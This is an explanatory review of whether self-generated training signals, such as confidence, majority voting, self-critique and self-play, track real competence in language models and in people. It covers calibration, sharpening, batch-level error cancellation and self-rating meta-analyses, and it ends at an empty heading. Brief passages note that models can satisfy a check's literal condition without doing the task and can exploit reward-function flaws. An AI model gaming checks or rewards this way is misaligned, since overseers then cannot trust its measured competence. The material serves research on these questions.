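# Whether self-generated training signals track real competence in humans and language models

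## What self-generated signals are and how competence and overconfidence are measured

A self-generated training signal is feedback that a learner derives from its own outputs or internal state and then learns from. The signal can be a feeling of confidence, agreement between several attempts at the same problem, a critique of one's own work, or the result of a game against oneself. People practise this way when they have no teacher, and developers now train large language models similarly. A language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. Developers use self-generated signals because human-checked answers are expensive. Such answers also become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields, according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues,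 2026).

Learners who grade their own work may raise their grades without improving the work. Competence here therefore means performance on tasks scored against a standard that the learner did not produce.

Suppose a student is preparing for an algebra exam from a problem book with no answer pages. When she feels sure of a solution, she moves on. Otherwise, she solves the problem again the next day by another route and counts the method as learned if the two results match. A training program can use the same book to have a language model answer each problem many times, then train it to give its most common answer more often. Neither the student nor the model is ever told whether an answer was right. If the student misremembers the rule for dividing an inequality by a negative number, she may use the wrong rule in both routes and get matching wrong results. A model's wrong answers can match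 for the same reason.

### Four signals, and where outside information enters

Confidence is the simplest signal. A person reports how sure she feels. Researchers can ask a model for a percentage, or compute its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. He et al. collect several formulas that developers have used as rewards. One averages the logarithms of the token probabilities over the answer. Another rewards low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. A cruder formula multiplies all the token probabilities, which favours short answers because each extra token multiplies the product by a number no larger than one. None of these formulas uses outside information, so any link they have with correctness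 comes from what the model learned before practice began.

Treating agreement among repeated answers as a sign of correctness assumes that right answers match while wrong ones differ. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of self-improving systems, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that this assumption fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, since repeated sampling may then amplify the error. The only outside information is the rule for deciding which answers count as the same, which is trivial to write for numbers but hard for essays. Confidence formulas and agreement both give an *intrinsic reward*, a training reward computed only from the model's own answers or probabilities.

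Some methods that start from agreement among a model's answers also use an answer key. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question and measured the share that matched the most common one. They then calculated how often answers with that share were correct, and trained the model to report this accuracy as its confidence. The model generated the answers it was trained on, but the confidence figures depended partly on the answer key.

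In self-critique, a learner evaluates its own work and uses the evaluation to revise the work or as a training signal. A student rereads her solution looking for a gap. A model writes a draft, a critique and a revised draft, and training then favours the revision over the original. Outside information usually enters through the criteria, though even with good criteria the model still makes the judgement. In Constitutional AI, which Ren and colleagues give as an early example, the model critiques and ranks its outputs against a set of written principles. Written criteria can make a model's judgements much more accurate. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a written rubric and from 0.64 to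 0.84 with one. These models were judging benchmark answers rather than their own, which is arguably easier, because a model can miss the same mistake when solving a problem and when marking its solution.

Self-play is training in which a learner competes with copies of itself or sets itself tasks to solve. When a chess player plays both sides of the board, the rules determine the result, regardless of her opinion of her moves. Yu and colleagues describe the traditional version for language models as a loop of proposing a task, solving it and evaluating the solution. The amount of outside information depends on the evaluation, so the name self-play gives little information about where the reward comes from. In Absolute Zero, a system that trains on programming tasks, the model invents the tasks, but running the code determines which solutions count as correct. R-Zero also has one model set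 problems for another, but according to He and colleagues, it scores the solver's answers by majority vote, so the solver learns from agreement between answers.

A program run is an *external check*, a test whose result does not depend on the learner's opinion. Reference answers, proof checkers and the rules of a game are others. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in fields where such checks exist. However, Ren and colleagues warn that a model can meet the literal condition of a check without solving the task behind it.

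### How a language model learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. For each question, the training program samples several answers from the language model, which differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each answer. The program then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that answers with high rewards become a little more likely and the rest a little less. Over many questions, the program searches for the parameters that give the highest expected reward over the answers the model would draw. Many versions subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from where it started.

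In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this procedure with a majority-vote reward. For each question, they sampled 64 answers, found the most common one, and trained on 32 of the samples. Each of the 32 received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers one question eight times and gives 42 five times, 36 twice and 40 once. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each 42 because 42 is the most common answer. A gold reward, which gives 1 to each answer that matches a reference answer known to be correct, does the same if the right answer is 42. If the right answer is 36, the gold reward gives 1 to each 36 instead, but the majority-vote reward still gives 1 to each 42 because it depends only on the model's answers, which haven't changed.

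Two measures of accuracy recur in this research. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling many answers to each question and averaging their accuracy, so some papers write avg@k for an average over k samples. *Maj@k* is the share of questions on which the most common of k answers is right. In the small case, if 42 is right, the estimate of pass@1 is five eighths, or 62.5%, and the majority answer is correct. If 36 is right, the estimate is 25% and the majority answer is wrong.

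Pass@1 and maj@8 can differ widely over a whole test. A model that answers each question correctly in exactly five of eight attempts scores 62.5% on pass@1 and 100% on maj@8. Training on majority votes could close that gap, because a model that learned to give its majority answer every time would score 100% on pass@1. However, the majority-vote reward does not measure competence. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the reward reaches its maximum while pass@1 is zero.

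### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence or a self-rating that exceeds actual performance. Moore and Healy (2008) found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that psychologists had used the word to mean three different things, and a ten-question quiz is enough to tell these meanings apart.

- *Overestimation* is too high an estimate of one's own score. A student believes that she answered five questions correctly and in fact answered three.
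- *Overplacement* is too high a ranking of oneself against others. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class did better.
- *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it.

By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement. These proportions matter because the forms can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. So if a study finds less overestimation after practice, we can't conclude anything about overplacement.

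Researchers most often measure overconfidence by asking people how likely it is that they got a particular item right. Moore and Healy object that this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is an instance of both. The same objection applies whenever researchers ask a language model for its confidence in each answer.

The review *Flawed Self-Assessment* reports that people's ratings of their own skill follow their performance only moderately or weakly. But a gap between a single overall self-rating and a test score does not reveal its cause. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that the person may generally give high or low ratings, or may be unable to tell her good performances from her bad ones. To separate these possibilities, researchers need a confidence rating for every answer.

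### Calibration and discrimination

With a rating for every answer, researchers can measure two separate properties. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Real data seldom contain enough answers at any exact level of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

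ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

A perfectly calibrated learner has an ECE of 0.

*Discrimination* is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and colleagues explain that AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

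A learner can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. For example, two learners might each answer 60% of questions correctly. Learner A reports 90% confidence every time. Learner B reports 95% when right and 85% when wrong, an average of 91%.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 91% |
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 31 points |
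| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The two learners are almost equally overconfident, and Learner B has the worse ECE, but only Learner B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who knew Learner B's habits could accept every answer given at 95%, reject every answer given at 85%, and never make a mistake. Learner A's reports don't help anyone choose among the answers. If Learner A reported 60% every time, the overconfidence would disappear, but the AUROC would still be 0.5. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme example of the contrast, in which a participant reports 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one and so has perfect discrimination but poor calibration.

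The example also shows a weakness of ECE, which is that its value depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins, Learner B's two confidence levels fall into different bins, and the large gap on the wrong answers counts in full. With five bins, both levels fall into the same bin, the gaps partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.31. ECE figures from studies that used different bins are therefore not strictly comparable.

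AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends partly on how well the learner does the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options. She is right only by chance, so she can't tell her right answers from her mistakes. Researchers can safely compare two AUROCs only when the learners are about equally accurate on the same task. Otherwise they need a measure of efficiency, which is how much of the information available for answering also went into the confidence ratings. The usual measure is the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, where d′ measures how well the learner does the task and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same ratings. Servajean and Servajean applied it to three language models. On a task of detecting whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of each of the other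 two models, but its lead in efficiency was too small to be conclusive in practical terms.

### Three questions for any study

To test whether a signal correlates with competence, researchers need only ratings and an answer key, and they can do it before any learning takes place. AUROC is a natural way to report the result. To test whether learning from the signal raises competence, they must measure performance against an outside standard before and after practice, preferably with a comparison group that practised another way or a second copy of the model trained on gold rewards. Testing whether learning from the signal reduces overconfidence requires measuring both confidence and accuracy before and after practice, because confidence can rise harmlessly if accuracy rises with it.

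These measures need not agree. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report confidence derived from its own agreement, ECE fell by 0.57 on average across three sets of questions and AUROC rose by 0.17, but accuracy did not measurably change. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) also found that confidence changed more than accuracy, but in that study the model became more overconfident as it trained on its own answers. A signal's correlation with correctness does not guarantee that training on it will improve learning either. Researchers measure the correlation before training, and a model rewarded for agreeing with itself will come to agree with itself more, including on the questions it gets wrong.

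## Theoretical results on what a learner's own outputs reveal about correctness

Models trained on the majority vote over their own answers often score higher on tests with answer keys. It is hard to see why, since the vote on a question only returns the answer that the model already favoured. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates this puzzle to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a model cannot create information it lacks by training on its own outputs. Part of the explanation for the higher scores concerns single questions, and part concerns what happens when one model trains on many questions at once.

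### When a vote gives the right answer

A vote can go wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, in which case unlimited samples would not help. It can also go wrong by bad luck, when the model favours the right answer but a small sample happens to contain more copies of another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two errors for a question with only two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability ρ, and the program draws an odd number m of independent samples, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the answer the model really favours is at most

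exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With 65 samples and ρ = 0.7, the vote picks the wrong answer at most 0.6% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the favoured answer is wrong, so the same bound means that the vote is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. Extra samples make the vote more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. Wang and colleagues add that nobody can generally tell the two cases apart without outside information, because a wrong majority can be as large as a right one.

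When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a similar bound, in which the error falls exponentially with the number of samples as long as the right answer is more probable than any other answer. How often this condition holds depends on the questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty.

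### Why training on the vote leads to certainty

He and colleagues worked out how a model's answers to a single question change when the program repeatedly rewards the majority answer. They penalize moving away from the current model by β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The standard solution for the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each response's current probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

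With a majority-vote reward, responses with the majority answer gain a factor of e^(1/β) and the others gain nothing. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

p_new = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, p ÷ (1 − p), because each optimal update just multiplies the odds by e^(1/β). Suppose that a model gives its favourite answer with probability 0.40, gives one rival with probability 0.35, and spreads the rest over other answers. With β = 1, three optimal updates have this effect:

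| Optimal updates | Favourite answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The calculation does not use correctness. Pass@1 on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the favourite is right and falls from 35% to 4% if the rival is right. This concentration of probability on answers the model already favoured is called *sharpening*. A smaller β speeds it up. With β = 0.5, one update raises the favourite's probability from 0.40 to 0.83.

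Under two assumptions, He and colleagues prove that the probability of the model's favourite answer converges geometrically to 1. The texts that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of all other texts converges to 0.

One is that the majority answer never changes during training. This is plausible when the model strongly favours one answer and the program draws many samples. *SIMIT* (2026), a work on adapting vision-language models to unlabelled test data, reports that under a related set of updates, an answer that starts with a probability of at least 0.75 has at least a 98% chance of keeping its majority through ten rounds of 32 samples. The majority is less stable when the leading answers have similar probabilities. In the example above, a vote of 32 samples would pick the rival answer roughly one time in three, and a single optimal update in the rival's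 favour would raise its probability from 0.35 to 0.59. Which answer becomes certain could then depend on chance in the early votes, especially if the updates are large.

The other assumption is that training keeps making progress. The theorem's main statement requires only that the favourite's probability rise at every step, which isn't enough, because a sequence such as 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, ... can rise forever without passing 0.50. The proof uses the stronger condition that every actual update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimal one. This fraction also determines the speed of convergence. When every update is optimal and β = 1, the remaining gap eventually shrinks to about 37% of its size at each step. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the gap shrinks to about 94%.

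The result also depends on the reference model. In the derivation, the penalty measures distance from the current model, so it resets every round. If it always measured distance from the original model, the best solution in the example would stay at 0.64 however long training lasted. A strong penalty of that kind can therefore prevent sharpening from reaching certainty. He and colleagues checked their assumptions on four single questions with 1,024 samples per vote, and the majority answer's share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

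He and colleagues only sketch a proof for the confidence rewards described earlier. If a reward is higher for responses that the model finds more probable, the optimal update increases the probability ratio between a more probable response and a less probable one, so the next round starts from a more lopsided distribution. Self-certainty does not fit this argument directly and needs separate analysis.

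A wrong reward is not always harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model with one question, that a reward error hardly matters if the model almost never gives the affected answer. Some errors even speed up learning. Training can stall when a mediocre answer attracts too much probability, and scoring that answer lower than it deserves then helps. However, neither exception applies much to a wrong majority vote. The vote always rewards the model's most frequent answer, which has a large influence on the update, and there are no mediocre answers when every answer is simply right or wrong.

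Sharpening explains part of the puzzle. If it acted on each question in isolation, pass@1 would rise to the initial maj@k. This would be a real gain in competence, but maj@k itself would not improve.

The same result implies that sharpening can make a model overconfident. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, that its majority answer to each has 40% of the votes, and that 60 of the majority answers are right. If vote share is used as the measure of confidence, the model is underconfident by 20 points. After complete sharpening, the share is 100% on every question but still only 60 answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 40 points. The vote shares are also all tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, so agreement can no longer help to identify the right answers.

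### Judging answers better than producing them

A learner could do better than its own majority answer if it could recognise good answers more reliably than it produced them. Huang and colleagues argue that models contain "hidden knowledge" of this kind, and that self-training makes it easier to access. On this view, self-training is consistent with the data-processing inequality because it gives the model no new information and only reduces the search needed to find a good answer.

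A model can fail to find its own most probable answer. Suppose that it begins with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it divides its probability evenly among four endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.15. After B, it gives one ending 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. A program that picks the most probable token at each step starts with A and arrives at an answer with a probability of 0.15. Given both answers, it is easy to compare their probabilities and see that the one starting with B is more likely. But finding the most probable answer can be very hard when answers are long and there are thousands of possible tokens at each step. Huang and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

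Their theory takes the log-probability of the complete answer as the reward. One algorithm samples many answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains the model to produce it. Once training raises the probability of the highest-reward answer above one half, picking the most probable token at each step is guaranteed to produce that answer.

The number of samples needed depends on *coverage*, the probability the model already gives to its best answer. Huang and colleagues average 1 ÷ (probability of the best answer) over all questions. If this probability is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.001 on the rest, the average is 501, almost all of it from the second half. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least roughly in proportion to this average. Such an algorithm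 therefore needs many samples to extract an answer that the model almost never produces. An algorithm that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer, but only when the class of possible models has a helpful structure.

These guarantees concern the model's most probable answer, which may still be wrong. Huang and colleagues support the link between probability and correctness with measurements. For example, Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones on MATH, a set of competition problems.

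*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account. In it, a model generates answers, scores them, and gives more weight to those with high scores. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the reweighted answers minus the accuracy of the original ones.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question. When it checks its answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. If it accepted 30% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, only 20% of the accepted answers would be right. If the model trained on exact samples of its own answers without any selection, the expected change from training would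 be zero.

Song and colleagues identify three requirements for improvement. The model's answers must vary, because selection cannot help if they are all the same. The scores it gives them must favour the better answers. The trained model must also closely reproduce the answers as reweighted by those scores, since the improvement is at least the accuracy gained by reweighting minus the accuracy lost in training.

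A judge can therefore overturn a majority. In the earlier example, the wrong favourite has a probability of 0.40 and the right answer 0.35. If the model accepts the favourite 30% of the time and the right answer 80% of the time, the favourite's weight becomes 0.12 and the right answer's 0.28, so training pushes towards the right answer. A majority vote would still pick the wrong answer, because it uses only the frequencies.

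Under this formula, a high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that reweighting will improve a model's answers. Reweighting compares answers to the same question, so a score that is the same for all of them changes nothing. A model's confidence can have a high AUROC over a whole test because it is lower on hard questions, even if it doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to a hard question. The model can then use its confidence to decide when to ask for help, but not to correct itself.

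Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models available in 2024. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the gap stayed below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, even though the largest answered about 41% of the questions correctly. This makes sense because a model that does not know a date has no independent way to check it. But even a task that is easy to check in principle isn't necessarily easy for a given model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, yet on four-by-four puzzles the three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of about zero, while the largest had a gap of 17 points and an accuracy of about 9%.

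For at least some methods of checking, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with the computation used in training, so these figures may be a poor guide to current models. When Song and colleagues repeated the procedure, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance that at least one of many samples was right also fell, possibly because the models had rejected rare but correct answers. Two models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap could explain, because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format.

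### Errors that cancel across questions

The analysis so far treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every question, and each training step updates them using a whole batch. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this sharing explains results that sharpening cannot. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes, its maj@64 on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If each question had sharpened in isolation, maj@64 would have stayed about the same.

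For each question, the training program calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change each parameter to make rewarded answers more likely. It adds up the gradients from the whole batch and moves the parameters in the combined direction. Wilson and colleagues measured that, at usual batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, and the rest comes from the other questions. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless many other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

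The batch updates from majority-vote and gold rewards differ only because of questions whose majority answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split this difference into two parts. *Shrinkage* changes the length of the gold update but not its direction, much as a smaller learning rate would. *Misdirection* is the part at right angles to the gold update, so it moves the model in a direction the gold update would not.

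Their Proposition 1 states how vectors add up. For B vectors with an average squared length of s² and an average pairwise alignment of ρ,

(length of the sum)² = B·s²·(1 + (B − 1)·ρ)

Alignment, ρ, is 0 if the vectors have no common direction and 1 if they are identical. The sum of 256 vectors of length 1 has a length of 16, the square root of 256, if their alignment is 0, and about 40 if it is only 0.02. The sum is longer because even a weak common direction accumulates, while the unrelated parts of the vectors partly cancel. The common direction starts to dominate the sum once the number of vectors, B, exceeds about 1/ρ, which here is 50.

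Proposition 2 applies this to wrong labels. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority, and let R be the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the gold update. Then

R² = ε · (s_e² ÷ s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)·ρ_e) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g)

where the subscript e marks the misdirected part of each error and g marks the gold gradients. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is 0 and R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If they do have one, R never falls below a floor of ε·(s_e ÷ s_g)·√(ρ_e ÷ ρ_g) in the limit of large batches.

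To see how much this matters, compare a model that is wrong on half of the questions for unrelated reasons with one that is wrong on only a tenth of them, but for related reasons. Set ρ_g to 0.02, let individual errors be as long as individual gold gradients, and give the related errors an alignment of 0.1. The formula gives these values of R:

| Questions in the batch | 50% wrong, unrelated errors | 10% wrong, related errors |
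|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.22 |

Frequent errors do more damage in small batches, but rare errors do more in large ones, even though they affect a fifth as many questions. The student who misremembers the rule for inequalities has related errors, since every inequality in the problem book reinforces the same bad habit. Arithmetic slips on different problems would be unrelated.

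Corollary 1 covers the extreme case of unrelated errors, where each gold reward is flipped at random with probability ε. If ε is 20%, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 0.6. The program subtracts each question's average reward before it updates the model, so only this difference affects the update. The expected update therefore keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.6 of its original size. In general, its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero when half of the rewards are wrong.

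However, the corollary does not cover a wrong majority, which is not a random flip. A wrong majority rewards every copy of a particular wrong answer and no copy of the right one. Proposition 2 covers this case, but it is an accounting identity and does not determine how closely the errors align, which has to be measured for each model and set of questions. Wilson and colleagues found almost no alignment in the majority-vote errors they measured on mathematics problems, while errors chosen by a common rule about answer length turned the update far from the gold direction.

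Their comparison also leaves out questions on which the model gets every sample wrong. For these questions, all the gold rewards are 0 and the gold gradient vanishes, but a majority vote may still reward the most common mistake. When Wilson and colleagues included questions without a gold signal, misdirection in their main model rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update in that batch, although the estimated average direction did not measurably change. On very hard material, a lot of misdirection may need to cancel out within large batches.

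Shared parameters can also spread mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in their reward functions. When each question had its own parameters, one question's exploit had no influence on another. With shared parameters, the influence was positive and grew as the same exploit worked on more questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this coupling between questions. Sharing parameters thus lets a model correct a wrong majority with help from other questions, but it also lets a common mistake replace correct answers on other questions.

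### Losing noise and losing knowledge

Averaging over a batch removes noise within one update. Repeated self-training can also remove noise across rounds, but the learner may lose some of what it knows in the process. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses this trade-off for linear regression, a much simpler learner than a language model. The learner first fits its coefficients to examples with noisy labels. In each later round, it labels new inputs with its own predictions and fits new coefficients to those labels.

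The learner has more coefficients than examples, so many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. Each round therefore preserves only the parts of the old solution that the new inputs cover. Noise points in all directions, so with twice as many coefficients as examples, each round halves the error it causes. A real pattern shrinks less if the inputs vary strongly along its direction. When that variance is 25 times as large as in other directions, the pattern keeps about 96% (25/26) of its size each round.

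Wu and colleagues' formulas show how the two effects combine. The table lists squared prediction errors for a pattern of size 1 and initial noise with a variance of 4.

| Round | Error from noise | Error from forgetting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
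| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |

The total error falls for three rounds, then rises. With unlimited rounds it would reach 25, the error of a learner that always predicts zero. So the learner improves at first without new labels, but only because it started with noise to remove. A pattern in a direction with no extra variance would lose half its size in every round, so weak but real patterns disappear along with the noise.

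The best time to stop self-training depends on how noisy the initial labels were, which the learner cannot determine from its own labels. Wu and colleagues can estimate the stopping time without a separate validation set, but their method uses the original labelled examples. Their analysis also assumes fresh inputs in every round and no filtering of the self-made labels. However, error similarly fell and then rose when they trained an image classifier on moderately noisy data.

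This failure differs from sharpening because the regression learner's predictions shrink towards zero, whereas a model that trains on its majority vote becomes more certain. Denoising and forgetting can explain why accuracy rises and then falls, but they can't explain overconfidence.

### What the theories predict and leave out

The accounts of single questions and of batches are compatible, since a batch of one question has no other questions to outvote its label. Together with the other results, they lead to predictions that researchers can test:

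- Training on one question alone should rarely change its majority answer. Training on a large and varied batch may change it, and may also improve answers to questions outside the batch.
- Majority-vote training should improve pass@1 more than maj@k.
- Self-checking should help more with reasoning that a model can verify than with facts that it simply does or doesn't know.
- A misconception that affects many questions should do lasting damage even if the overall error rate is low, and larger batches should not repair it.
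- When a learner repeatedly refits itself to its own labels, noisier initial labels should allow more useful rounds.

None of these theories reliably predicts the outcome of a long training run. Wilson and colleagues' propositions compare updates at a fixed set of parameters, but each update changes the model that produces the next votes. To a first approximation, the distance between a majority-vote run and a gold run is the learning rate times the sum of the errors at every step. A run that is 100 times longer therefore ends up 10 times further away if errors at different steps are unrelated, and 100 times further away if they share a direction. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would, and gold training still ended with higher majority accuracy on held-out questions. Nine steps are too few to tell whether the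 drift stays small over hundreds.

The theories also do not cover people or the confidence a model states in words, which may differ from its vote shares or token probabilities. The results on voting assume that a learner can produce many independent answers to the same question, but a student solving a problem a second time usually remembers something of the first attempt.

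## People's self-ratings compared with their test scores

Researchers have compared people's ratings of their own ability with their measured performance in thousands of studies. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many such studies. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

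The 22 correlations ranged from 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as telling whether someone is lying, to 0.63, for language. All the others were below 0.40. A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found an average of 0.32. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pooled 67 studies of language alone, with more than 68,500 participants, and found a correlation of 0.466, which is lower than the earlier figure for language but still well above the average for other skills.

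### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

Suppose a student's self-rating is higher than those of 84% of her classmates, which puts it one standard deviation above the mean. If self-ratings and test scores have a correlation of 0.3 and both follow a bell curve, her expected score is only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 62nd percentile. About two thirds of students with her self-rating would score between the 26th and 90th percentiles. About two thirds of all students score between the 16th and 84th, so her self-rating narrows the range very little.

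Under the same assumptions, the probability that the more confident of two randomly chosen people gets the higher score is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians.

| Self-ratings compared with performance | Correlation | Chance that the higher self-rater scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 53% |
| Average of the 22 meta-analyses | 0.29 | 59% |
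| Later meta-analysis, all skills | 0.32 | 60% |
| Later meta-analysis, language | 0.466 | 65% |
| Earlier meta-analysis, language | 0.63 | 72% |

These percentages resemble AUROC values, but they compare different people rather than one learner's answers.

Imprecise measurement partly explains why the correlation between self-ratings and test scores is weak. A short test gives a noisy score, and people don't rate themselves the same way every time. Zell and Krizan found that correcting for measurement error raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35 in ten meta-analyses that reported both figures.

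People may also have a general level of confidence that has little to do with the task. In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two research teams that disagreed about the answer jointly tested 942 US adults on tasks designed to make performance random. Confidence on one task still predicted confidence on another. Such a tendency would affect self-ratings without making them better guides to skill.

### Why some self-ratings are more accurate

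People's self-ratings match their performance more closely when they rate a specific skill than when they rate a general ability. In seven meta-analyses that compared the two, Zell and Krizan found an average correlation of 0.28 for specific self-ratings and 0.18 for global ones. A basketball player who rates her free-throw shooting is rating the same skill that a free-throw test measures. If she rates her athletic ability instead, she can define it by the sports she plays best.

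Correlations were also higher for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones (0.32 against 0.26), and for simple tasks than for highly complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Experience gives people more feedback, and a simple task requires them to judge fewer skills at once. However, each comparison rests on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

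The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.30 when performance was scored objectively and 0.22 when supervisors, teachers or coaches judged it. Supervisors make errors of their own, which weaken the correlation even if employees rate themselves accurately. But each average comes from only four meta-analyses, and the objective group includes the unusually high result for language. Without that result, the other three average about 0.19, so the higher average for objective scoring depends on one meta-analysis.

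Zell and Krizan found that people rated themselves about as accurately after taking a test as before it (correlations of 0.29 and 0.27). Timing made no significant difference in the later language meta-analysis either, but it did have an effect in the later meta-analysis of all skills. In language, the correlation varied with the criteria people received for judging themselves, whether they had training in self-assessment, and how many questions the self-assessment form had. These findings suggest that people judge themselves better when they know what standard to apply.

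A correlation does not show whether people rate themselves too high. If every student in a class overestimated her score by exactly 20 points, the correlation between estimates and scores would be perfect. To measure overestimation, researchers need to ask for self-ratings in the same units as the scores.

### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

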